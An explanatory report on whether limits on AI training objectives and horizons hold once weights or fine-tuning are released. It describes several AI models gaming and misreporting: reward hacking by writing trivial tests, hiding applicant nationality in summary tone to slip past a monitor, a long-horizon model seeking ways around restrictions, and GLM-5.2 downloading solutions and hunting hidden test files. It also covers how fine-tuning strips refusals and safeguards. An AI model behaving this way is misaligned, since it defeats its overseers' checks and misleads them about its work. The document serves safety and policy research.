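# Making limits on AI reward type and training horizon hold after release: rules for model weights and fine-tuning access

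## What would be limited, and how do other people get to train a model?

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A developer sets the weights by training, and anyone with a copy of them can continue the training. Some proposals for making advanced AI safer would limit which behaviour a developer may reward when training a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time), and how long a stretch of action the reward may cover. A rule of this kind is a training-objective limit.

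A limit on reward type or training horizon binds only the developer. Customers may later retrain the model through a paid service, and if the company publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power may do so. Three kinds of release rule could help the limit hold: withholding weights above some level of capability, opening access in stages, and testing the model again when fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) becomes available. How well each would work depends on exactly what the limit restricts and what each kind of access gives outsiders.

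### Pretraining and post-training

Training starts with pretraining. The developer runs a huge body of text through the network, which outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any document plausibly and has learned much of what the training text contains, but it is a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

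All later training is called post-training. Vedder recounts in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* how laboratories scaled next-token prediction on scraped web pages from GPT-2 onward, and from about 2023 added curated chat and code data to draw out better behaviour. Training on this curated data is still imitation, because the developer supplies good answers and adjusts the weights so that the model produces similar ones.

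In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the model try the same problem several times and favours the attempts that beat the group's average. Unlike imitation, which trains a model towards answers that somebody has already produced, RL trains it towards whatever scores well, including things that nobody had thought of.

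### Reward type

A limit on the training objective can restrict what earns the reward. Under outcome-based reward, the grader scores the final result of a task, whatever steps led to it. For a coding task, the grader might run the finished program and count the tests it passes. Under process-based reward, an overseer (a person or another model) scores each step on its merits without waiting for the result.

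Developers like to reward outcomes because they are often easy to check. But this can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes this as routine in current systems, which hard-code the expected answers to tests, train on test data or play down problems in their work.

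The line between the two types of reward is easy to blur. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, ranks six ways of scoring a step by how far the score depends on real consequences. At the safe end, the overseer predicts whether the step would help them finish the task themselves. At the other end, the overseer lets the agent play out the whole task and then converts the final reward into a score for each step, which is ordinary outcome-based training. A rule that only required a score for every step would permit both.

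### Horizon

The other thing a limit can restrict is the horizon, meaning how far ahead in a sequence of actions a reward can lie and still shape an earlier action. It follows from the quantity that reinforcement learning tries to raise, the discounted return. For an action at step t, the return is

G_t = Σ γ^k · r_(t+k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, … to the end of the episode.

Here r_(t+k) is the reward that arrives k steps later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. An episode is one complete attempt at a task.

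Episode length sets where the sum of rewards stops. If an episode is a single coding session, nothing the program does next week can strengthen or weaken anything the model did in that session. The discount factor, γ, sets how quickly rewards lose weight within the episode. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its value and one a hundred steps away for almost nothing. At γ = 0.99, the reward a hundred steps away still counts for 37%. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts for each action. At γ = 1, every reward in the episode counts in full, so only the episode's length limits the horizon.

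A rule could therefore cap the discount factor γ or cut off the sum of rewards after a fixed number of steps, M. Farquhar and colleagues point out that discounting reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, while a cut-off gives rewards beyond it no direct weight. If the cut-off allows several steps, more distant rewards still have an indirect influence, because they shape the later actions, and those actions affect the return of the earlier ones. The researchers expect this influence to do less harm than openly optimising over the full episode, though they call its effects hard to predict.

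A limit stated in steps also needs a definition of how big a step is. The paper defines a step as ending when a reward arrives or when the environment responds in a way the model could act on. A step could therefore be one line of dialogue or an entire program, and the paper recommends keeping each step well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable damage.

### A two-step hack

Suppose a model must write a function that sorts a list of numbers. It works in two steps, first writing ten tests and then the function. An overseer gives the tests a reward of at most 0.10. A program then runs the function against those same tests and gives a reward equal to the fraction it passes. The figures are invented, but the weighting follows an experiment in *MONA*.

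| What the model does | Mark for tests | Score for code | Return at step one, γ = 1 | Return at step one, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes ten varied tests, then makes an honest but imperfect attempt | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Repeats one test with an already sorted list, then returns the input unchanged | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

With γ = 1, the trivial tests lead to more reward, so training makes them more common. Each action looks acceptable on its own, since the repeated test is correct and returning the input satisfies it. With γ = 0, the reward for the test-writing step depends only on the overseer's mark, which is slightly higher for the varied tests, and a function that returns its input fails those tests. The hack gains 0.20 at the coding step and loses 0.01 at the test-writing step, so it increases the discounted total reward whenever γ exceeds 0.05. Halving γ from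 1 to 0.5 would therefore still leave the hack with the higher reward.

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, applies the γ = 0 case. The model learns each action only from that action's own reward, and foresight comes from an overseer, who approves actions based on how useful they look for the rest of the task. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, using 649 problems for training and another 500 for evaluation. The model already solved such problems too well for training to show any effect, so they told it to play a bad programmer. Ordinary RL and MONA used identical rewards, but only ordinary RL passed the code's score back to the test-writing step.

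After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents wrote better code. By about step 500, the ordinary RL agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. On a sorting problem, it did what the table describes, partly because of a small penalty for long programs, while the MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary RL earned more of the measured reward but did worse on the good tests the researchers had set aside.

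Their loan experiment gives more direct evidence about which of the two limits matters. A model summarised a loan application and then made a decision using only the summary, while a monitor penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality. The data was built so that nationality predicted the "right" decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. An agent that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.4 in reward. Ordinary RL exceeded that ceiling without triggering the monitor, because the tone of its summaries revealed nationality. They described the same finances less favourably for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent stayed near the ceiling, so shortening the horizon stopped a hack that a process score on each summary had not.

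Shortening the horizon was not enough by itself either. When the researchers based approval on a frozen model's eventual decision, which is in effect an outcome, the smuggling came back despite the one-step horizon. A limit on only reward type or only horizon would have failed in this setting.

These environments are small and staged, and the ones that involve language models are two steps long. The researchers tested longer sequences in a toy grid where an agent earns extra reward by blocking a camera, and the hack became more frequent as the horizon lengthened. A mistake also makes the loan result harder to interpret. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still left them out. They suspect that earlier training had already made the model less likely to mention nationality.

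MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. A model can still hard-code the expected test outputs, flatter a user or persuade an overseer to approve a bad step. MONA also removes an incentive for long schemes without guaranteeing that the model will avoid them, since it may have picked up the tendency elsewhere.

### The case for limits, and the replies

People worried about rewarding models for results before these experiments were published. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay from late 2024, accepts reinforcement learning that makes a model more helpful but objects to the open-ended kind that makes it more capable by rewarding it for solving problems. The essay argues that imitating human text puts little pressure on a model to exceed human level or deceive strategically, while rewarding solutions strengthens planning. Rewarding solutions also turns the model's written reasoning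 into a means to a result, so the text may stop showing how the model reached its answer. The same concern about planning underlies proposals to regulate long-term planning agents, which are systems that plan toward a goal over long horizons more effectively than humans do.

One commenter replied that a model that reasons aloud does more of its work in readable text, and is safer than an equally able model that relies on a stronger network to answer directly. Much of the disagreement is over whether to compare models of equal ability. The essay's author objected to doing so, arguing that the first priority is to stay below dangerous levels of ability. Another commenter thought the debate was moot, because people want systems that do their work for them and will build agents regardless of the law.

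Developers have already built models that work over long horizons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, designed to work unattended for very long periods, that disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. The model also kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had given up, and some of its steps looked acceptable individually but added up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, trained the model further, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited use. Keeping the long horizon and monitoring the model's behaviour is the main practical alternative to limiting the training objective.

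Farquhar and colleagues thought the systems of early 2025 were too weak to need MONA and recommended improving monitoring first. They doubt that monitoring will be enough for much stronger systems, particularly if developers train against the monitor, because a model can then learn to evade it.

The MONA paper also acknowledges that the method can reduce capability. It gives the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts until they saw how the game went. An overseer who could not see the point of the move would not have approved it. How much capability is lost depends on how good the overseer's foresight is. The paper proves that MONA finds the best possible policy when approval is ideal, and that it does at least as well as an expert when approval is based on how well that expert would expect to do after each action. The loss between those cases is unknown.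 It would be greatest for discoveries that people cannot anticipate, which are also among the strongest commercial and scientific reasons for using reinforcement learning.

Other features of training besides reward type and horizon shape a model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. In this literature, a reward-seeker is a model that habitually reasons about how to obtain reward and acts on that reasoning.

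An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests why the variety of training environments would matter. Reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards, can be reinforced in every environment, and practice in one carries over to others, whereas a trick that works in only one environment is reinforced only there. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out rarer, provided training includes enough different environments. It must also give an advantage on average and transfer at least as well as local skills. The author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, and a commenter objected that if reward-seeking merely adds a layer on top of local skill, training should favour the skill alone.

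Training can also strengthen a trait that isn't itself rewarded. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), reward depended only on the hidden quality of an action, yet a trait became more common when the researchers correlated it with quality and less common when they made the correlation negative. A regulator who approves the rewarded behaviour has therefore not approved everything that training will strengthen.

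Evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and found no such effect. One course participant's replication on a different model cannot overturn the o3 result, but it counts against assuming that reward-seeking is an automatic result of training.

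Reinforcement learning can also make models behave in ways that safety researchers want. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The model improved on alignment tests outside the training domains, although other models gained much less. A blanket limit on reinforcement learning would prevent this use too.

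### Five routes to a model

Outsiders reach a model by several channels, which differ in how much control the provider gives up.

| Channel | What an outsider can change | Can the provider revoke it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inference only | The prompts, tools and software around the model; none of its weights | Yes, by closing the account |
| Hosted supervised fine-tuning | The weights, through example answers that the customer supplies | Yes, by refusing the job or shutting off the tuned model |
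| Hosted reinforcement fine-tuning | The weights, through tasks and a grader that the customer chooses; the horizon, as far as the service allows | Yes, by the same means |
| Gated download | Everything, including reward and horizon, for recipients whom the provider approves | Only on paper: a licence can end, but the copy still works |
| Open weights | Everything, for anyone | No |

Inference means running a model without training it. A customer with only inference access can still put the model in a loop with tools and a long-term goal, so a limit on training never fully limits use. Inference and both kinds of hosted fine-tuning are forms of structured access, in which the provider controls access to the model and can monitor it or cut it off. Cutting off access does not take back text or code that customers already have.

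Hosted reinforcement fine-tuning is the first kind of access that gives customers substantial control over the training objective. Instead of supplying example answers for the model to imitate, the customer supplies a grader that determines what earns reward, and may base reward on outcomes even where the developer had to base it on approval. The provider can still inspect the grader and cap the length of episodes, but not once the weights leave its servers.

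A project of this sort can be small. Samyani and Jozdien trained GPT-OSS-20B through Tinker, a hosted training service, in 100 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts, or 51,200 attempts in all. Because the model has open weights, OpenAI could not have stopped them by closing an account. Olmo 3's developers went further and published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which let vigji compare them. An outsider can start from the earlier version and replace that stage of training with a different one.

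## Why does a limit on the developer's training not bind the next trainer?

A limit on training objectives governs how one developer trains a model. A release gives others the model's weights, a file of numbers with no record of which rewards shaped them. Anyone who has the file can train the model further with a different reward and a longer horizon.

Removing the limit may take only a very small change. Someone with a copy of the MONA-trained weights from the coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues could change a setting in a training script so that the code's score again counts toward the reward for the test-writing step.

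If the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders cannot train the model further without the developer's permission. Once the weights are released, a limit can still hold in practice if further training costs more than outsiders can pay, or if the weights are hard to retrain.

### Reachable capability

A released model's test score is a poor guide to what other people can make of it. A more useful quantity is its reachable capability, the highest capability that further training within a given budget could draw from a set of weights. Let S(W) be the score of weights W on some fixed test, with fixed tools and a fixed time limit, and let B be a budget. Then

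R(W, B) = the maximum of S(T(W)), over every training procedure T that costs no more than B.

The budget B must include everything training uses: computing time, example data, practice tasks, graders and skilled staff. When B is zero, R equals S(W). R never falls as B grows, because a trainer can leave money unspent. At very large budgets, R hardly depends on W, since the trainer could discard the weights and build a comparable model from scratch.

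A training limit lowers S(W), but it need not lower R. As an invented example, suppose a base model scores 2 on a test of long software projects. Post-training under a limit raises its score to 10, while unrestricted post-training uses 5 units and raises it to 30. If the developer publishes the base model alongside the finished one, anyone with 5 units can repeat the unrestricted training and reach 30, however the developer trained its own copy.

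If the developer publishes only the finished model, the outsider starts with a model that already follows instructions and retains most of what it learned in pretraining. Raising its score from 10 to 30 might take 4 or 6 units. The limit then lowers the score by 20 points for someone who does no training, but possibly not at all for someone with a budget of 6 units. To lower R at that budget too, the limited training would have to make the weights harder to train, which rewarding different behaviour doesn't do by itself.

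Nobody can compute R exactly, because nobody can try every procedure. A training run shows only that R is at least as high as the score it reaches. The malicious fine-tuning tests that developers run on their own models before release also give only a lower bound.

### What post-training added to GLM-5.3

A Chinese model from August 2026 shows how much room a finished model can leave. Z.ai, which TechNode describes as the international brand of the company Zhipu, built *GLM-5.3* on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to post-training. Its own tests gave these results:

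| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Work at a computer's command line, up to ten hours per attempt (%) | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Marathon | Long software engineering projects (%) | 19.4 | 42.5 |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Attack development tasks solved, out of 869 | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | The same tasks with more time | 39 | 130 |
| ExploitBench | Attacks on hardened software (%) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
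| CyberGym | Finding and confirming flaws in source code (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 |

GLM-5.3's training used rewards for results and long horizons, both of which a training-objective limit would restrict. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes a practice task in which the model received a machine learning engineer's working environment and had to find out why a training pipeline had slowed down, speed it up, and prove that the output hadn't suffered. Other tasks resembled several days of work by a senior engineer, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

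Z.ai needed more of these environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them and some of the reward signals. A separate grader agent checked that each task was solvable and then scored the attempts. Z.ai built each grader without showing it the reference solution, and trusted its verdicts only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one.

Accounts differ on how far Z.ai meant to produce the hacking skill. KrASIA reports Z.ai's explanation that the skill emerged as the company trained the model on longer and more varied software work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* agrees that Z.ai didn't intend to double the ExploitBench score, but adds that the company had deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws. On either account, training for one purpose raised R on a test the trainer wasn't aiming at. A trainer outside the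 developer could do the same without noticing.

Outside tests also suggest that GLM-5.3 is more capable than GLM-5.2. The research firm Artificial Analysis scored GLM-5.3 at 60 on its index of economically useful tasks, 7 points above GLM-5.2. FrontierSWE, a ranking of models on hard software projects, placed GLM-5.3 second and GLM-5.2 fifth. The ExploitGym figures are weaker evidence because Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 through the tasks only once and describes the test set-up for that model but not for GLM-5.2.

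The case is weak evidence about outsiders, though, because the trainer was the original developer, which had its own computing clusters and staff and a large stock of practice environments. The result shows what R is at a frontier company's budget, but not what a university group or a criminal gang could reach.

The starting model wasn't trained under any limit either. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the first model in the series, describes reinforcement learning on more than 10,000 software environments. GLM-5.2 also went through long-horizon reinforcement learning, with a method that Z.ai's collaborators published in July 2026. So GLM-5.3 doesn't demonstrate the first stage, in which a limited model becomes a competent agent. It does show that a model can have had plenty of outcome-based training and still perform far below what its weights can reach. A model with no such training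 would presumably have more room to improve, with easier gains at the start.

It is unclear which weights the result applies to. The Batch describes GLM-5.3 as a fine-tuned version of GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, but Z.ai says only that the two models share a base. If Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 from that base, the scores are a lower bound on the capability that training can reach from the base, and weaker evidence about the finished GLM-5.2.

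### A trainer closer to an outsider

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a smaller group trained another company's open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, to repair real software. The researchers were at Tsinghua University, though the two lead authors did the work as interns at Z.ai. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of repair tasks, rose from 23.0% to 29.8%.

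Hou and colleagues' method, SAO, handles long episodes by carrying credit from each action to the next. An agent's work alternates between the model's actions and the environment's replies. SAO skips the replies and links the estimated value of one action directly to the value of the next, so a success at the end can strengthen choices made many turns earlier. In testing, episodes ran to as many as 300 turns. MONA cuts this link, and Hou and colleagues put it back as a routine part of training weights that another company had published.

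A gain of 6.8 points is modest beside Z.ai's, and it took some skill to get. In the mathematics experiments, the standard version of GRPO broke down after about 160 training steps, while SAO kept improving for around a thousand. SAO also depends on a value model, a second network that estimates how well an unfinished attempt will turn out, and the version used for the published results is not public. *Li²SAO* (2026) built a light substitute without it. The substitute did worse than GRPO on single-turn reasoning problems but better on multi-turn agent tasks, and an improved version matched or beat GRPO early in training and later reached a higher peak. That paper appeared in October, three months after the original, so withholding the supporting tools and the weights' training history slowed outsiders down by only months.

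Size is a larger obstacle to retraining. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up about 1.5 terabytes before any training begins. Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, records about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month and lists 37 compressed copies, but only three fine-tuned versions. People may well retrain the model without publishing the result, but the small number suggests that few who download it change how it behaves.

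The need for expert staff may shrink. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI agent can post-train another model, and GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 where GLM-5.2 scored 31.7. If agents take over more of this work, the same money will buy more training, and R at a fixed budget will rise even for weights released years earlier.

### Learning from a stronger agent's records

A model can also learn long-horizon behaviour without any reward, through a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A trainer runs a capable agent on many tasks and records its trajectories, meaning the full sequence of reasoning, commands and replies. The trainer then trains a weaker model to imitate these records token by token, as in pretraining.

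*GLM-5* shows how much of an agent's training can take this form. Zhipu trained the model on synthetic agent trajectories before post-training. It then had the model imitate a large collection of recorded coding and agent work, with an emphasis on long tasks. Zhipu kept mistakes in the records but excluded them from the training signal, so that the model learned to recover from errors without learning to make them.

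A weaker model can learn to predict the next action of an agent that was planning ahead. This training uses no reward, so a rule on reward type would not apply to it. A cap on the discount factor or on the number of steps would not apply either, because there are no rewards to sum in the return G_t.

The exemption is even harder to defend when a model imitates its own successes. Suppose it makes attempt τ with probability p(τ), and the trainer keeps only the attempts that succeed. Let r(τ) be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A small step of imitation on the attempts kept then moves the weights, on average, in the direction

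Σ p(τ) · r(τ) · ∇log p(τ) = ∇ Σ p(τ) · r(τ), summed over all attempts.

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in weights that raises a quantity fastest, and the sum on the right is the model's success rate. The trainer has therefore done outcome-based reinforcement learning over the whole episode using only an imitation algorithm. If a limit on training objectives didn't cover selecting examples by result, the developer or anyone else could easily get around it.

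The last stage of GLM-5's training is even harder to classify. Earlier versions of the model, saved after their own reinforcement learning, act as teachers. The new model produces text, and each token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token divided by the model's own. Formally, this is process-based reward with the shortest possible horizon, because the teacher scores every step without waiting for the result, and the update for each token uses only that token's score, which amounts to γ = 0. But the purpose of this stage is to restore skills that the model learned in earlier stages, some of them through outcome-based reward, and then partly lost.

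Farquhar and colleagues met the same problem in the loan experiment when they based approval on a model's eventual decision. A workable limit would have to cover the origins of a teacher's judgement and of recorded trajectories, as well as the training run being inspected. A developer can document those origins for its own models, but an outsider who downloads a set of trajectories has no reason to.

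The headline figures make the effect of imitation look clearer than it is. Before applying SAO to mathematics, Hou and colleagues had Qwen3-30B imitate solutions by GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that alternates between reasoning and running Python code. Qwen3-30B had already scored 85.0% without Python on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Imitation raised its score with Python from 14.6% to 80.4%, so it taught the model to work in many small steps with a tool but didn't make it better at mathematics. The outcome-based training that followed raised the score to 97.3%.

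The next trainer can use imitation to turn a limited model into a competent agent with little computing power, then use reward to improve it further. In a July 2026 statement on open-weights models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. Safeguards on the stronger model don't fully prevent this. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes attacks that use a safeguarded frontier model to improve an unrestricted open one, without directly asking the frontier model for anything harmful.

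### Can weights resist retraining?

If developers could publish weights that respond badly to the kinds of training a limit rules out, the limit would still hold when someone else trained the model. Researchers have worked on this mostly for dangerous knowledge, and the most durable results come from controlling what the model learns during its original training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter flagged documents by keyword, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of them. The strictest version discarded about 8% of the pretraining documents, with no visible loss of unrelated ability. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the missing kind of text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.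 The filtered models resisted far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, whose safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps.

The attack ran for ten thousand steps, which is a lot by the standards of this field, but it took only 17 hours on two processors. It used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the models' pretraining data, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is "not a very large amount". Anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers place more hope in a shortage of data. Their dataset and tests, which cover fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Their filtered models could also answer questions about the missing subject when the relevant text was in the prompt.

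Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect a model that has already learned the unwanted material. One technique, circuit breaking, changes the network's internal activity on harmful examples to an unrelated pattern while preserving it on harmless ones. Another, latent adversarial training, disturbs the internal activity to bring out the bad behaviour, then trains the model not to show it. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking quickly failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A user adapting such a model to a new job could therefore remove the protection by accident.

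*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. It describes the practical aim as making harmful retraining burdensome. In the notation above, tamper resistance can't cap R for every B, but it may raise the B required for a given score.

A newer approach tries to make the unwanted part of a model removable. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at AE Studio and Anthropic, 2026) describes adding a small module to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject. During pretraining, virology text always updates the virology modules but only sometimes updates the shared weights. Deleting those modules afterwards removes much of the model's knowledge of virology. The developer could keep the modules for trusted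 customers and delete them before publishing the weights.

The researchers measure how much knowledge of a subject remains by how far through its training an ordinary model was when it predicted text on that subject equally well. With accurate labels on all the data, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject. With labels on only half the data, the modular model kept the equivalent of 60% of normal training on the deleted subjects, while filtering left 85%. Both the gap between kept and deleted subjects and the resistance to fine-tuning increased as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In absolute terms, however, bigger models still retain more knowledge of the deleted subject than smaller ones, as Roland and colleagues note in a summary of the work.

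Their attack used about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect partial recovery with a larger budget. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary. The company has not used the method in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. The researchers also don't know how post-training would affect the separation between modules. This matters more here, because limits on training objectives apply to post-training and most of an outsider's work is post-training.

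### Knowledge, planning and disposition

A limit on training objectives is meant to keep a model from acquiring planning skill and dispositions such as reward-seeking, rather than facts. Methods that suppress a model's knowledge of virology may not work on planning skill or dispositions.

Filtering training data seems to work less well for dispositions than for scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared their own success with other groups' attempts to filter toxic and generally harmful text. Those attempts gave no consistent protection against fine-tuning, and sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a disposition doesn't need precise knowledge and can emerge from many sources. Casper and colleagues make the same distinction in their review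 of the wider evidence, and add that filtering also seems to fail for narrower scientific topics.

That evidence concerns toxicity and compliance with harmful requests, and nobody in these studies tried to filter out reward-seeking. And if training on rewards can produce reward-seeking, as the o3 results of Højmark and colleagues suggest, then a starting model free of it gives no lasting protection, because the next trainer's rewards can produce it.

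Planning skill is closer to a capability, but filtering it out of the training data would still be difficult. A developer could leave out recorded agent trajectories, and perhaps the long software project histories that *GLM-5* used, about 160 billion tokens of problem reports and the code changes that answered them. But ordinary text such as histories, manuals and project reports also contains plans, and removing all of it would damage skills that every user wants. Ordinary software engineering is largely planning, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate a target capability from desired ones that overlap heavily with it.

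A shortage of data would also be much less of an obstacle than it is in biology, where teaching a filtered model about pathogens requires finding expert text. Teaching a model to plan requires tasks and a way to check the results, and the model generates its own training data by attempting the tasks. Software provides plenty of both tasks and checks, and Z.ai has already had agents build the tasks.

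A developer could test this directly by routing recorded agent work into a removable module, deleting the module, and measuring how many steps of outcome-based training it takes to recover the lost skill. Until someone runs this test at a realistic scale, a regulator has no good reason to treat published weights as resistant to training for long-horizon planning.

### What a limit still buys

A limit on the training objective is still useful, because anyone who wants a long-horizon agent from limited weights has to do the training that the developer left out. That takes hardware, practice tasks, graders and a good deal of repair work. *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* (The Decoder) reports that during reinforcement learning, GLM-5.2 downloaded solutions from the web and searched for hidden test files. Zhipu had to build a filter, backed by a second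 model acting as judge, to block the cheating without stopping the run. The limit works against the many people who would happily download a finished agent but will not do this work, though it does nothing to stop a determined laboratory.

It also gives others time to prepare. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so a well-equipped company that knew the model well needed about two months between releases to make the gains in the table. A capable outsider would probably need longer. A delay of some months can be valuable if others use it, for instance to fix the software flaws that a stronger agent would find. It is much less valuable if the developer repeats the same release every year and nobody prepares.

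When a developer stops training early, others can make the easiest remaining gains with little compute, while the developer's own tests show a reassuringly low score. With the invented figures used earlier, a regulator who looked only at the finished model would see 10 and might approve the release of a model whose reachable capability was 30. A limit on training could therefore make a release look safer than it is, unless the decision to release rests on an estimate of R.

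A training limit is most dependable inside the company that adopts it. Developers run their most capable models on their own systems first, often with broad access to code and computing power. OpenAI's long-horizon model, for example, misbehaved in internal use, and a limit on its training would have applied in full, whatever later happened to its weights. Someone who mainly fears an accident at a leading laboratory can therefore support training limits without any rule on release. But release rules are also needed to keep anyone from building a long-term planning agent, because a single well-funded trainer with a copy of the weights could build one.

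## How can a developer test what further training would produce?

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can estimate what outsiders could train the model to do by training a copy toward the behaviour it worries about and measuring the result. OpenAI did this in 2025 for biology and cybersecurity, but not for planning over long horizons, which a training-objective limit restricts.

### Why prompting is not enough

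Most safety tests do not change the model's weights. Testers write prompts, read the answers and record the worst ones. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that this gives only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, because nobody can search all the possible inputs. There are more 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. Someone who has the weights can also change them, which no prompt can reproduce.

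Their experiments show how much prompting can miss. The researchers took Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which train a model to lose a body of knowledge, in this case biology with dangerous uses. They saved versions at several stages and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each model in eleven ways, five using prompts and six altering the weights or the network's internal activity.

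The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. After training with the unlearning method that had the best overall score, it answered 26% correctly, which is close to guessing. The best prompt attack raised that only to 28%, so a tester who only wrote prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat unpublished prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, on 60 of them.

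All the models came from one small family, and the attacks recovered knowledge that pretraining had already put there. Building a planning skill that post-training never developed probably takes far more than 16 steps. So a short fine-tuning attack also gives only a lower bound on what further training would produce, and for planning that bound may be very loose. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), on why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues, assumes an attacker who chooses the data, the objective and the number of updates, so a tester has to vary these too.

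### The gpt-oss study

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. The researchers imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker could extend the model's post-training but could not build an equal model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used the reinforcement learning system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

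They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and with some adjustment the model kept its general ability. They then trained it further in two domains.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to alternate between reasoning and browsing the web. They used public and internal biology datasets, along with the browsing tasks behind OpenAI's Deep Research product. In early runs, the model fell furthest short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had OpenAI's o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

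In cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a program or system to retrieve a hidden string. It had a Linux terminal with hacking tools, and a browser that blocked pages containing solutions. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for testing, along with five simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where an attack takes several linked steps.

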